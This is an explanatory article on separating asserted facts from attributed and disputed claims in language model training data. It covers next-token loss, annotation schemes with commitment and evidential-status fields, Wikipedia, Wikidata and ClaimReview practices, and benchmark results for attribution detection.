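# Separating established facts from attributed claims in language model training data

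## Asserted, reported and disputed claims, and how a language model learns from them

Language models get most of what they can state about the world from documents that people wrote. Those documents mix claims that their writers assert with claims that their writers only report, and some of the claims are disputed or false. Anyone who prepares such text for training has to decide how to distinguish these claims, because a model trained on a company's announcement may later repeat what it said as fact.

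Take three news articles about an invented heart drug, each with one sentence on what the drug did:

- The drug halved deaths.
- The maker said the drug halved deaths.
- The regulator disputes that the drug halved deaths.

All three contain the same *claim*, a statement that can be true or false, whoever makes it. Philosophers have long separated a claim from the act of putting it forward. Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, observed that a proposition may occur "now asserted, now unasserted" and still be the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that whatever one person asserts, another can believe, know or doubt. The three authors differ in what they vouch for:

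| Sentence | What its author puts forward as true | Author's position on "the drug halved deaths" | Named source's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug halved deaths | The drug halved deaths | True | No named source |
| The maker said the drug halved deaths | The maker made a statement | Unknown | Maker: true |
| The regulator disputes that the drug halved deaths | The regulator disputes a claim | Unknown | Regulator: false, or at least unproven |

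"The drug halved deaths" is an *asserted claim* when it stands alone, because the author presents it as true. In "The maker said the drug halved deaths", it is an *attributed claim*, which the author reports as someone else's without necessarily vouching for it. A *named source* is a person or body to whom a text attributes a claim, such as the maker or the regulator. The *document source* is where the text came from, such as a publisher or a web address. If the maker posts "The drug halved deaths" on its own website, the text has no named source, and only the web address identifies the claim as the maker's.

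*Author commitment* is how far the author presents a claim as true, possible, false or unknown. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) illustrates it with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The author is committed to the company's having said so. The company presents the phasing-out as true, but the author's position on whether it is happening is unknown. *Towards an Inferential Lexicon of Event Selecting Predicates for French* (2017) analyzes "Peter affirmed P" in the same way, with P certain for Peter and the author taking no specific position. The author's commitment depends heavily on the verb. For example, "The maker proved that the drug halved deaths" would commit both the author and the maker to the claim.

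Commitment also comes in degrees. Saurí and Pustejovsky, in *Are You Sure That This Happened?*, separate polarity (whether the text presents an event as happening or not happening) from certainty (whether it presents the event as, for example, probable or only possible). A *hedge* is a word or phrase that lowers the certainty, like "may have" in "The drug may have halved deaths". Hedges are easy to confuse with attributions, which identify who made a claim. "The maker said the drug may have halved deaths" contains both, and it attributes the hedge to the maker.

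Grammar also doesn't always show how an author is using a source. *FactAppeal* (2025) distinguishes sentences that cite a source to support a factual claim from sentences that only report what someone said. "The maker said the drug halved deaths" could be either. The author may be citing the maker as an authority if the article is about heart disease, but may only be reporting the announcement as news if it is about the maker's share price.

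None of this fixes the claim's *evidential status*, which is how well the world supports it: established, disputed, refuted or unsettled. Suppose a larger trial later finds that the drug had no effect on deaths. The plain sentence is then false. "The maker said the drug halved deaths" remains true, because the maker did say it, and so a true report carries a false claim. Automatic checkers trip over exactly this. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents, as its title indicates, a judge that blamed AI agents for mistakes they had only reported. (A hallucination, in this literature, is a plausible falsehood that a model produces.)

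### What next-token training rewards

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, they start with random weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and adjust them using a huge body of general text. In *finetuning*, they continue training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the broader term *post-training* for everything that refines the model after pretraining.

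Pretraining, and finetuning on documents, normally use the same measure of error, the *next-token loss*. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For a text of K tokens, *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the loss in a form equivalent to

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(x_k \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1})$$

Here θ is the model's weights, and p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. With logarithms to base 2, the loss on a token is zero if the model gave it probability 1, one bit if it gave it 1/2, and 6.6 bits if it gave it 1/100. Training adds up these losses over the whole corpus and adjusts the weights to lower the total.

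The formula has terms for the text and the model's predictions, but none for whether the text is true. Suppose 100 documents contain the words "In the trial, the drug", and 70 of them continue with "halved deaths" while 30 continue with "made no difference". If the model has no other information, its loss is lowest when it gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, whether or not the drug works. *PretrainRL* (2026) makes the general point that a model takes on the imbalances in how often facts appear in its corpus, and calls this a primary source of hallucination.

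Correct statements may still have an advantage in training because they are consistent with each other, while errors vary. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models trained from scratch, mostly on mathematics. Each problem in the main corpora appeared twice, once solved correctly and once with an error. Krestnikov measured how much probability the trained model gave the correct solution, relative to all the wrong solutions the error generator could have written. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. With random errors, the correct solution got 59.0% in a model of 86 million parameters. With errors that all followed one consistent false rule, it got 48.8%, which is no preference after accounting for completion length. When the consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the model preferred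 the error in 90% of pairs.

These models are tiny by commercial standards, and they learned one of Krestnikov's false rules less well than the truth, for reasons that remain unclear. But the pattern is worrying for the drug example, because journalists who misremember the trial will make different errors, while forty websites that copy a press release will all repeat the same one.

A model can reach a lower loss by learning who says what than by only copying how often each claim appears. Suppose that, of the 100 documents in the earlier example, the 70 are press releases from the maker and the 30 are reviews by the regulator. A model that cannot tell them apart has an average loss of 0.88 bits on the choice between "halved deaths" and "made no difference". A model that uses the earlier text to identify the type of document can predict each continuation almost perfectly, which brings its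 loss on that choice close to zero.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, derived the size of this gain for an artificial language. Every text in it names a subject and an attribute, then another subject and another attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that can tell from the opening pair whether the text is a truthful one will predict the final attribute better. When the number of possible attributes is very large, its saving is

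$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

which is 0.88 bits at ρ = 0.7, the same sum as for the drug, and reaches its maximum of one bit at ρ = 0.5. Transformers (the standard design of language model) that the team trained on this language did come to separate true from false texts internally. But "true" here means the attribute that appears most often with a subject in the training data, so a falsehood that most documents repeat would count as true. The evidence that real text has the required structure is also thin. In a corpus of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that pairs of event mentions from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance predicts (0.09% against 0.04%). Those labels record how the article presents an event, so what clusters is denial, and denials are often correct.

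*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a simpler demonstration. Andreas generated an "encyclopedia" of 10,000 documents from three kinds of author. Some believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. No document was labeled with its type of author. After training a small language model on the collection, Andreas could identify the type of author from the model's internal state at the fifth proposition with 98% accuracy. Setting that internal state to the average for one type of author made the model write that type's propositions 89% of the time. The model had learned which claims go together, even though the corpus as a whole contained contradictions.

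*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) extends the idea to real text by hypothesizing that truthful authors are similar enough for a model to treat them as a group. It leaves open whether such a group reflects truth or only surface features of truthful writing, such as an encyclopedic style. The difference matters here because a drug company's press office can also write in that style.

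So a model can reduce its loss by learning "the maker says the drug halved deaths" as a fact about the maker. It can also do so by becoming more likely to write "halved deaths" after any mention of the drug, and the same weights are used for both. Experiments are needed to determine which of the two a given model has learned.

### Reading a document and training on it

A model can get the maker's sentence from its prompt or from its training data. If a user pastes the article into the prompt, the weights don't change, and the model still has the words "The maker said" available when it answers. Training on the article changes the weights slightly, but the model doesn't have the text when it later answers questions, so it loses any part of the attribution that the change in weights didn't preserve.

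Language models can be far better at using facts in the prompt than facts they were finetuned on. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), versions of GPT-3 given a statement linking a name and a description in the prompt could nearly always reverse it, with accuracies between 96.67% and 100%. In a related test, the smallest version was finetuned on such statements, and its accuracy in the opposite order was 0%. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored near the ceiling with the whole dataset in the prompt and near zero after plain finetuning. Adding a model's inferences from the documents to the training data largely closed the gap, and finetuning did somewhat better when the facts belonged to a larger coherent structure. In *Can Language Models Learn While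 They Think?* (2026), after most of a book was cut from the prompt, updating the weights on the full book recovered none of the lost accuracy.

These experiments concern recall and reversal and do not test attribution directly. But they show that we cannot assume a model will learn the distinction marked by "The maker said" from training just because it handles the phrase correctly in a prompt.

Models handle attributed claims imperfectly even when the attribution is in the prompt. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured how far a new piece of information moved models' stated probability for a hypothesis. In 13 of 15 model configurations, the probability moved less when the information was introduced with "Someone said that" than when it was presented as something learned, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. Caution about hearsay may not fully explain this, because in several configurations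 the anonymous report also made the models move in the wrong direction more often. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found that models answering from documents sometimes dropped the attribution, and presented a senator's opinion about TikTok as an uncontested statement.

Several of the training experiments use *low-rank adapters* (LoRA), which reduce how many numbers must be trained during finetuning. The developer freezes the original weights and, for each chosen weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it as a correction. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

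*Loss masking* drops chosen tokens from the loss, so the model receives them as context but is not trained to predict them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) masked the web address they placed before each document, because training on it had slightly hurt performance in early trials.

### Four choices for someone preparing data

A developer who finds the maker's claim in a corpus can remove the text, but this also removes the true and useful information that the maker announced the figure and the regulator objected. Removing every false claim would not prevent all false statements by the model either. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even on error-free text. For example, they expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its corpus appear only once.

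Rewriting keeps more of the text. The developer could change the press release's "The drug halved deaths" to "The maker said the drug halved deaths", if a person or program knows where the text came from. Automatic rewriting can also remove attribution. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes this problem in the memory stores of AI agents. In its example, a system takes the remark that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and records that Alice is now an administrator, without noting that this was hearsay.

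Labelling leaves the wording unchanged and adds a *source label*, a piece of text or a token that indicates where the document came from or how reliable it is. The web addresses that Gao and colleagues added are labels of this kind. They are easy to add because most web corpora already record them, but an address identifies only the document source, so a newspaper's address in front of the maker's sentence gives the model no information about the maker.

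The remaining option is to leave the text as it is and correct the model afterwards. Kalai and colleagues note that several post-training methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (in which people's ratings of answers guide further training), have reduced how often models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Many people can recognise those falsehoods. An obscure claim about one drug is harder to correct, because whoever corrects it must know that the model has learned it and what the regulator found.

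## Deciding which label a claim should get

Developers have to classify the maker's claim before they can remove, rewrite or label it. A single "true" or "false" label isn't enough, because a true report can contain a false claim. If the drug does nothing, an annotator (a person who labels text) has no good option for "The maker said the drug halved deaths". Marking it "true" could teach a model that the drug works, and marking it "false" could teach the model that the maker never made the claim. The two labels also don't cover claims that nobody has tested properly.

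An annotator can avoid this by filling in three separate fields for each claim:

- who makes the claim: the author, a named source, or nobody (when a text only denies it)
- author commitment: true, possible, false or unknown
- evidential status on a stated date: established, disputed, refuted or unsettled

Here, a claim is "disputed" if reliable sources seriously disagree about it, and "unsettled" if there is too little sound evidence to judge it.

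An annotator can usually tell from the text alone who makes a claim and how far the author commits to it, and those labels change only if someone edits the text. Evidential status depends on trials and records outside the text, and can change suddenly. Commitment and evidential status also vary independently, since an author can assert a refuted claim or doubt an established one. With four levels of commitment and four statuses, there are 16 combinations, which a true/false label would reduce to two.

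Suppose the maker published its trial in January 2024, the regulator published objections in February, and the three news articles appeared in March. The claim "the drug halved deaths" would then get these labels:

| Sentence | Who makes the claim | Author commitment | Evidential status on 1 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug halved deaths | The author | True | Disputed |
| The maker said the drug halved deaths | The maker | Unknown | Disputed |
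| The regulator disputes that the drug halved deaths | Nobody named; the regulator disputes it | Unknown | Disputed |

The status is the same in every row because all three sentences contain the same claim. Only the plain sentence's author made a mistake, by asserting something that was in dispute. The other two sentences each contain a second claim, that the maker or the regulator took a position. That claim needs its own labels, which should record that the author makes it and presents it as true, and that anyone can check it against the press release or the regulator's report. Annotators should therefore label each claim rather than each sentence.

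### Working rules from Wikipedia, Wikidata and fact-checkers

Wikipedia's editors similarly decide whether to state a claim in the encyclopedia's own voice or attribute it to someone. Under the site's neutrality policy, they state uncontested facts from reliable sources directly, but attribute opinions and any factual claims on which reliable sources conflict. If a drug's maker reports that the drug halved deaths and the regulator disputes this, an article could attribute the result to the maker and mention the dispute, but could not state the result as fact.

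The policy also rules out attributing a claim that nobody disputes, because attribution makes a fact look contested. "According to the maker, the heart pumps blood" is accurate, but a reader may wonder who thinks otherwise. A developer who attributed every claim in a corpus as a precaution would create false doubt about many established facts.

Wikipedia's page on controversial articles warns editors that "claimed" suggests the writer's doubt, where "said" would be more neutral, and that "is alleged" is no use without the name of whoever alleges it. The page also tells editors to attribute each sentence, not just the paragraph. This is good advice for training data because developers often cut long documents into pieces, and a cut can separate a claim from an attribution two sentences earlier.

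Wikidata, a database edited by volunteers, separates the source of a claim from its standing. According to *Help:Ranking*, each value given for something like the population of Canada ideally has references, which record only where it came from. It also has a rank, which shows whether editors consider it the most correct value. The default rank, "normal", implies no judgement. Editors give "preferred" to the most current value or the one that best represents consensus, and "deprecated" to errors and to ideas that people once believed but that were never correct, such as the Earth being the centre of the cosmos. A standard query returns the preferred values, or the normal ones if there are none, and leaves out deprecated values unless the user asks for them.

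Wikidata editors deprecate errors instead of deleting them partly so that nobody adds the same error again. A developer could likewise keep a list of refuted claims, so that new copies from other websites get the right label immediately. Editors can also record why they deprecated a statement. The reasons Wikidata lists include "person found to be alive", for a mistaken date of death, and "election result invalidated".

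Ranks still combine how recent a value is with how well supported it is, which the three-field scheme keeps apart. "Preferred" can mean either newest or best supported. A contributor on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikidata's contributors discuss technical changes, complained that "normal" similarly covers both values that were once valid and present-day minority views. A date next to each evidential status would distinguish these cases.

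Editors also seem to record few disputes. In *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata Cultural Heritage records*, Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues found a debate about who made the work for only 0.4% of Wikidata's visual artworks, against 8.5% in the RKD catalogue of Dutch art. They call the Wikidata figure suspiciously low and suggest that difficult and ambiguous procedures could explain it. The collections are not directly comparable, because the RKD deliberately gathers contested and discarded attributions. Even so, the gap is about twentyfold, so the lack of a "disputed" mark on Wikidata is weak evidence that experts agree.

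Fact-checkers have their own format, ClaimReview, which is code they add to a web page so that search engines can recognise it as a fact check. Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data* illustrates it with a check of the claim "The world is flat". The code identifies an invented Square World Society as the author of the claim, a columnist as the author of an article containing it, and a fact-checker as the author of the review, which rates the claim 1 out of 5, or "False". This is most of what the drug example needs, but no field in Google's guide records author commitment, which here means whether the columnist agreed with the Society.

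Fact-checkers' ratings are also hard to combine. Google notes that their rating schemes can differ subtly, "particularly for intermediate values", so a developer who collects "mostly false" ratings from several organizations may be mixing different definitions.

ClaimReview has lost its best-known use. Google (2025) announced in June that it would stop giving pages that use the format a special display in search results, saying that the format was not commonly used in Search and that the display no longer added much for users. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, objected in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that the new results omit the fact-checker's conclusion. The charity had received Google funding to develop fact-checking tools, so it had a stake in the decision, as did Google. According to Poynter (2025), the journalism institute that houses the International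 Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), a Google spokesperson told the network that the company's tests had shown no effect on traffic to the pages.

The format is still part of Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages. According to Schema.org, Google's index showed between 1,000 and 10,000 domains using *claimReviewed*, the property that holds the text of the claim, in August 2026. Poynter put the number of tagged fact checks at more than 250,000 and reported that some fact-checkers use the tags to supply cues to chatbots. These labels are useful, but they are few compared with the size of a training corpus, and they cover a skewed sample of claims because fact-checkers tend to pick ones that look doubtful.

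### When the evidence changes

Suppose the dispute over the drug continues like this:

| Date | Event | Evidential status of "the drug halved deaths" |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | The maker publishes its trial | Unsettled |
| February 2024 | The regulator objects to the analysis | Disputed |
| June 2025 | The journal retracts the trial because of faulty data | Unsettled |
| March 2026 | A larger independent trial also finds that the drug halves deaths, and the regulator withdraws its objection | Established |

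The entries for who made the claim and how far each author committed to it stay the same throughout.

Marking the claim "refuted" in June 2025 would be a mistake, because the retraction removes the evidence without showing that the drug fails. "Refuted" would be right if the larger trial had found no effect. An annotator who treated every retraction as a refutation would have mislabeled the claim for nine months.

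The regulator's reversal affects two claims, one about the regulator's position and one about the drug. "The regulator disputes that the drug halved deaths" was true in March 2024 and is false two years later. Wikidata's rule is that editors add an end date to a statement that was correct for its period, rather than deprecate it. The claim about the drug becomes "established" because of the new trial. If the regulator had changed its mind for legal or political reasons, with no new evidence, only the record of its position would need to change.

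A developer also has to find every document that contains the claim. This is easier if they all point to one shared entry for the claim's evidential status, because one correction then covers them all. Schema.org's definition of *Claim* allows such links between different wordings of the same claim, but it defines no other relations between claims, so it has no standard way to record that one claim contradicts another. Correcting the entry also does not change a model that has already trained on the old label.

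### Hard cases

*Contested values.* No trial can establish or refute "The drug is too expensive", because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what a life-saving drug should cost. The annotator can record who says it and leave evidential status blank. Wikipedia's policy allows editors to report that someone calls genocide evil, but not to state in Wikipedia's own voice that it is evil. There is often a related factual claim that can take all three labels, such as "The drug costs $40,000 a year".

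*Expert consensus with a credible minority.* If 95 of 100 heart specialists accept the new trial and five publish serious doubts, a better entry is "established" with the dissenters listed by name, because "disputed" would suggest an even split and "established" alone would hide the five. Wikidata's editors can similarly note who disputes a statement. Wikipedia's policy gives a rough way to tell a credible minority from a negligible one, which is that if a significant minority holds a view, it should be easy to name prominent people who do. Editors are meant to judge a view's prominence from reliable sources, not from polls of the public or of each other.

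Some apparent disagreements are only differences in method. When two surveys give different lengths for the same river because they measured it differently, the annotator should record the method alongside each figure.

When a source makes a claim about itself, the annotator needs to consider whether the source controls the matter, or at least has special knowledge of it, and whether it has a reason to mislead. If a drug maker says "We will stop selling the drug in May", that is good evidence of its plans, because the maker decides them. But the maker does not decide whether the drug halved deaths, and it profits if people believe so. Even a sincere plan may fall through, so "The maker said it would stop selling the drug in May" is safer than "The maker stopped selling the drug in May".

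The scheme needs an extra commitment value for fiction, such as "not asserted", because a novelist who writes "The drug halved deaths" is not presenting this as true of the real world. "Unknown" would wrongly suggest that the novelist might be. Annotators also can't assume that everything in a novel is false, since a story about an imaginary drug may correctly place Paris on the Seine.

In satire, the author writes a claim as though it were true and expects readers to see that it isn't. The annotator should mark author commitment to the literal claim as "false", but may not be able to recognize the satire from the sentence alone. If another website copies the joke without naming the satirical magazine, the annotator loses the best clue. This is a reason to keep the original document source wherever it is known.

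Some claims were true when written but have since become outdated. A 2005 article that calls Hillary Clinton a senator was right, but a model trained on it could give a wrong answer about her current job. The annotator can use the article's date to rewrite the claim as "Hillary Clinton was a senator in 2005", which remains established. The annotator should also replace words like "now", "currently" and "last year" with the dates they refer to.

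### Who decides what counts as established

The main objection to the evidential-status field is that whoever fills it in gains power over what a model presents as fact. A reader who distrusts a published fact check can examine its reasoning, but someone who asks a model about the drug sees neither the label nor the reasons for it. The same label may also affect answers to millions of people.

Labels could also preserve a mistaken consensus. Di Pasquale and colleagues give the example of the painting *Girl Reading a Letter at an Open Window*, whose attribution moved from Rembrandt in the eighteenth century to Hooch in 1821 and to Vermeer in 1860. A careful annotator in 1830 might have marked "Hooch painted it" as established. If a developer had then removed every text that disagreed, a model trained on the rest would have had little chance of giving the right answer or the arguments for it.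 Wikidata's ranks would not have prevented this, because editors use them to show the consensus of the time.

The fact-checkers who make such labels are also open to financial pressure. IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) found that, across 137 organizations, Meta's fact-checking programme supplied an average of 34.3% of revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% a year earlier, while grants supplied 46.2%. One company's change of policy can therefore reduce the supply of new labels, though these figures do not show that funders influence verdicts. Fact-checking projects are already closing faster than they open. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 10 new projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped, which left 437 active by June 2026.

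The editorial *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* lists a crisis of legitimacy among fact-checking's problems, alongside financial and technological ones. In *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, Jacobson (2026) reported that Angie Drobnic Holan, the IFCN's director, told the conference that critics had accused fact-checkers of bias "even when we made every effort to be fair", but neither the accusation nor her denial measures bias.

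One reply to the objection is to date every label. "Established on 1 March 1830" is a more modest claim than "established", and the date lets later developers find old labels and recheck them. Fact-checkers have some of the tools for this. Schema.org's *expires* property lets a publisher give a date after which a fact check may no longer be relevant, and Full Fact's *Describing corrections, retractions and fact checking interventions* recommends consistent use of publication and modification dates. But a date helps only if someone acts on it. Google dropped the publication date from its ClaimReview guide in 2022 because its search display did not use it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removes datePublished Property From Fact Check Structured Data* (2022). Rechecking also takes labour, which is a problem when fact-checking projects are closing.

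Another reply is to publish the criteria for each label so that outsiders can challenge them. This makes the labeller's power visible but doesn't remove it, because the label still depends largely on whose disagreement counts. Wikipedia's neutrality policy relies on reliable sources. Wikipedia's page on NPOV ("neutral point of view") disputes has a looser test, under which editors should present a matter as disputed if a significant number of interested parties disagree, however wrong the editors think they are. Suppose several large trials find that the drug does nothing, but thousands of patients insist it saved them. The claim is refuted under the policy and disputed under the looser test. Developers have to choose between such rules, and can at least say which one they chose.

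Using several annotators protects against individual slips and eccentric judgements. To find out how much protection they offer, a developer can measure how often annotators agree and correct for the agreement that chance would produce. The usual measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of claims on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each had used every label as many times as they did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

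Correcting for chance agreement matters most when disputes are rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 90 of the same 100 claims "established" and 10 "disputed". They agree on 83 established claims and 3 disputed ones, for a total of 86%. Chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. A developer who reported only the 86% would hide the fact that the annotators agreed on only three of the 17 claims that at least one of them marked "disputed".

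Annotator agreement should therefore be measured separately for each field. Annotators may often agree on the named source, which they can usually find in the text, but agree much less on evidential status. Google's ClaimReview guide requires fact-checkers to explain their ratings, but neither it nor Wikidata's ranking rules require anyone to measure how often two people would choose the same rating or rank.

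High agreement would not settle the objection either, because annotators with the same training or politics can make the same mistake. Two experts in 1830 could both have said Hooch. Recruiting annotators with different views helps, as does keeping each person's label so that a majority vote doesn't erase the minority's. Keeping separate judgments has precedents. Google once let a page carry a separate ClaimReview entry for each reviewer of the same fact, according to Search Engine Journal, and Wikidata lets editors list competing values together if each has a source.

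Making attribution the default is the reply that takes the most power away from the labeller. An annotator would record who made each claim and how far the author committed to it, and would fill in evidential status only if the claim met published criteria. An annotator in 1830 could have recorded that scholars then attributed the painting to Hooch, and that record would still be true. Attributing every claim can create the false doubt that Wikipedia's policy warns about, so the criteria have to allow ordinary uncontested facts to go without attribution. Someone must still decide which facts are uncontested, but that decision is easier to defend for "the heart pumps blood" than for the result of a single drug trial.

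## Finding attributed claims in a large body of text

Annotators could record who makes each claim and how far the author commits to it for a few thousand sentences. A pretraining corpus can contain billions, so a developer needs a program for both jobs. (Evidential status has to come from outside the text.)

In the sentence "The newspaper reported that the minister denied that the drug halved deaths," a program has to find the claims, the words that attribute them, and the people or organizations that made them. It then has to work out who is quoting whom and how strongly each source commits to each claim.

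### From a sentence to its labels

The example contains three claims: that the newspaper reported something, the minister denied something, and the drug halved deaths. Many datasets mark each claim by a single event word, here "reported", "denied" and "halved", which is easier to score than a whole clause. Nouns are harder to mark because a word like "acquisition" can refer to a particular purchase that happened or only to a general topic.

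Next, the program looks for a *cue*, a word or phrase that signals attribution, such as "said", "according to" or "allegedly". A list of cue words isn't enough, because some of the words have other uses, as in "That said, the drug halved deaths". A claim can also be attributed without a cue. In "The maker was jubilant. Its drug had halved deaths", the second sentence may well be the maker's view.

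Texts often refer to the source of a claim with a pronoun. *DirectQuote* (2021), a dataset of quotations in news articles, lets annotators mark "she" as the speaker and leaves identifying her to a separate step. If they can't find a suitable speaker nearby, they enter "NONE". A developer needs a similar entry for "allegedly", which shows that someone else made the claim but not who. Without one, a program might attribute the claim to the author.

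When one source quotes another, the program has to keep them in order. In the example, the minister's position comes to us through the newspaper, and the newspaper's comes through the author:

| Event | Author's position | Newspaper's position, according to the author | Minister's position, according to the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| reported | True | – | – |
| denied | Unknown | True | – |
| halved | Unknown | Unknown | False |

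If the program shortened this to "the minister says it is false", it would omit that the author never vouched for the minister having said so. The newspaper may have misquoted the minister.

Filling in the cells means recording how committed each source is to the claim. By convention, "said" usually leaves the author's own position unknown. But if a reputable newspaper writes "The company said its profits rose", many readers will conclude that the newspaper believes the claim. The convention is still safer for training data, because it doesn't require a program to guess which companies a journalist trusts.

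Errors add up over these steps. If a program got each of the five right 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right for 59% of claims.

### Collections annotated by hand

Developers train and test such programs on text that people have annotated. Saurí and Pustejovsky built an influential early collection, *FactBank 1.0* (2009), from 208 news documents, 183 of which came from an earlier collection called TimeBank. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which published it, FactBank has about 9,500 events.

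FactBank's annotators gave each event a separate value for each source, including the author. A value combines a certainty (certain, probable, possible or underspecified) with a polarity (positive, negative or unknown). In "The drug did not halve deaths", for example, the halving is certain and negative for the author. The polarity can be unknown even when the source is certain. In "The maker knows whether the drug halved deaths", the maker is certain, but we can't tell whether the drug halved deaths.

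These values convert fairly easily into the four levels of author commitment. Certain and positive events become "true", certain and negative events become "false", and underspecified events become "unknown". Probable and possible events both become "possible", which loses the difference between "probably" and "perhaps".

In the CoNLL-2010 shared task, research teams competed to find sentences with uncertain information in biology papers and Wikipedia articles. For the biology papers, they also had to mark which words each hedge covered. In "The drug may have halved deaths, and it costs $40,000 a year", for example, the doubt doesn't extend to the price. But teams didn't have to identify whose doubt it was, so a program that did well could still confuse an author's own doubt with doubt expressed by the drug's maker.

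Pareti describes the Penn attribution corpus, PARC 3.0, as containing around 20,000 attributions, each with its source, cue and content marked. In "The maker said the drug halved deaths", the source is "The maker", the cue is "said" and the content is "the drug halved deaths". The content can range from one word to several sentences, and the source and cue can interrupt it, as in "The drug, the maker said, halved deaths." The source may also be missing.

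A program can learn from PARC's spans where an attribution begins and ends, which FactBank's single-word events don't show. A developer needs both kinds of annotation, because the spans alone don't show how strongly anyone commits to the content.

*An Attribution Relations Corpus for Political News* (2018) described the existing collections as limited in size and completeness, and introduced a larger one, PolNeAR. Incomplete annotation affects scores as well as training, because a program that correctly finds an attribution the annotators missed is marked wrong.

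### Can language models do it without training?

In 2025, Murzaku and Rambow tested seven language models on FactBank. The models had to list every event and every source in a sentence, and label each source's position on each event as "true", "false", "probably true", "probably false" or "unknown". The prompt explained the rules, but the models had no training on the task.

The team tried two set-ups. In one, the language model did everything from a single prompt. In the other, DeBERTa, a smaller model the team had finetuned to recognise FactBank's events, found the events first and the language model did the rest.

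The scores combine two measures. *Precision* is the share of a program's answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the correct answers that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An answer counted only if the source, event and label all matched FactBank. The F1 scores, in percent, were:

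| Model | All sources, single prompt | All sources, with event finder | Author only, with event finder | Nested sources only, with event finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.1 | 72.0 | 77.6 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.2 | 70.4 | 77.6 | 21.4 |
| o1 | 65.0 | 70.3 | 78.9 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.2 | 68.7 | 73.2 | 22.9 |
| o3-mini | 62.4 | 65.5 | 75.2 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 65.3 | 18.2 |
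| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.1 | 58.8 | 66.0 | 19.9 |

"Nested" here means any source other than the author, so the last column includes simple cases like "The maker said". The best overall score was 72.0, above the previous record of 69.5 set by a model finetuned on the task. The test set had only 280 sentences and the team ran each model once, so small gaps between models may be noise, but the gap between the last two columns is far too large to be.

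The models do so badly on nested sources partly because FactBank names a source by one word, so that "Trurit Inc." becomes "Inc." Murzaku and Rambow used GPT-4o to convert the models' answers to this format, which raised R1's nested score from 17.5 to 25.3. Giving GPT-4o the correct source during conversion raised the score only to 27.1, so most of the difficulty has other causes.

The team sorted R1's 326 errors on nested sources. In 123, R1 gave the wrong source, and in 77 it missed an event. In the other 126, it either gave the wrong label or marked a word that FactBank doesn't count as an event. One of these two groups had 73 errors and the other had 53, but the paper's text and appendix differ on which was which.

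Some of these errors are worse than others for someone preparing training data. Sometimes R1 gave a company's name where FactBank has "it", and a developer would prefer the name. But R1 also often put the author in place of the nested source, which attributes the maker's claim to the journalist. Some label errors were similar. R1 tended to label events like the buying in "Mary offered to buy an apple" as "true" or "probably true", when they should be "unknown" because an offer isn't a purchase.

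The event finder improved the overall score by an average of 5.7 points but the nested score by only 2.0, so finding events isn't the main obstacle to a higher nested score. Having the events helped more on ModaFact, an Italian collection that labels only the author's position. R1 scored 38.6 there from a single prompt and 63.6 when given the events, close to the 64.4 of a finetuned model.

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later ones may do better. Price is another obstacle, since Murzaku and Rambow report that o1 cost up to $75 for one run over the 280 test sentences. At that rate, a billion sentences would cost about $270 million. Even if prices fell a hundredfold, many developers would want a smaller model for most of the work.

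### Small models and kinds of source

*FactAppeal* tested whether models small enough for this could learn the task from examples. Two annotators marked 3,226 sentences from English-language news articles published between 2020 and 2022. They marked each factual claim, whether it appealed to a source for support, and whether the appeal was a direct quotation or a paraphrase. They also marked the source, its credentials, and who received the information, when and where.

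About 66% of the appeals were paraphrases. A program that searched only for quotation marks would therefore miss most of them.

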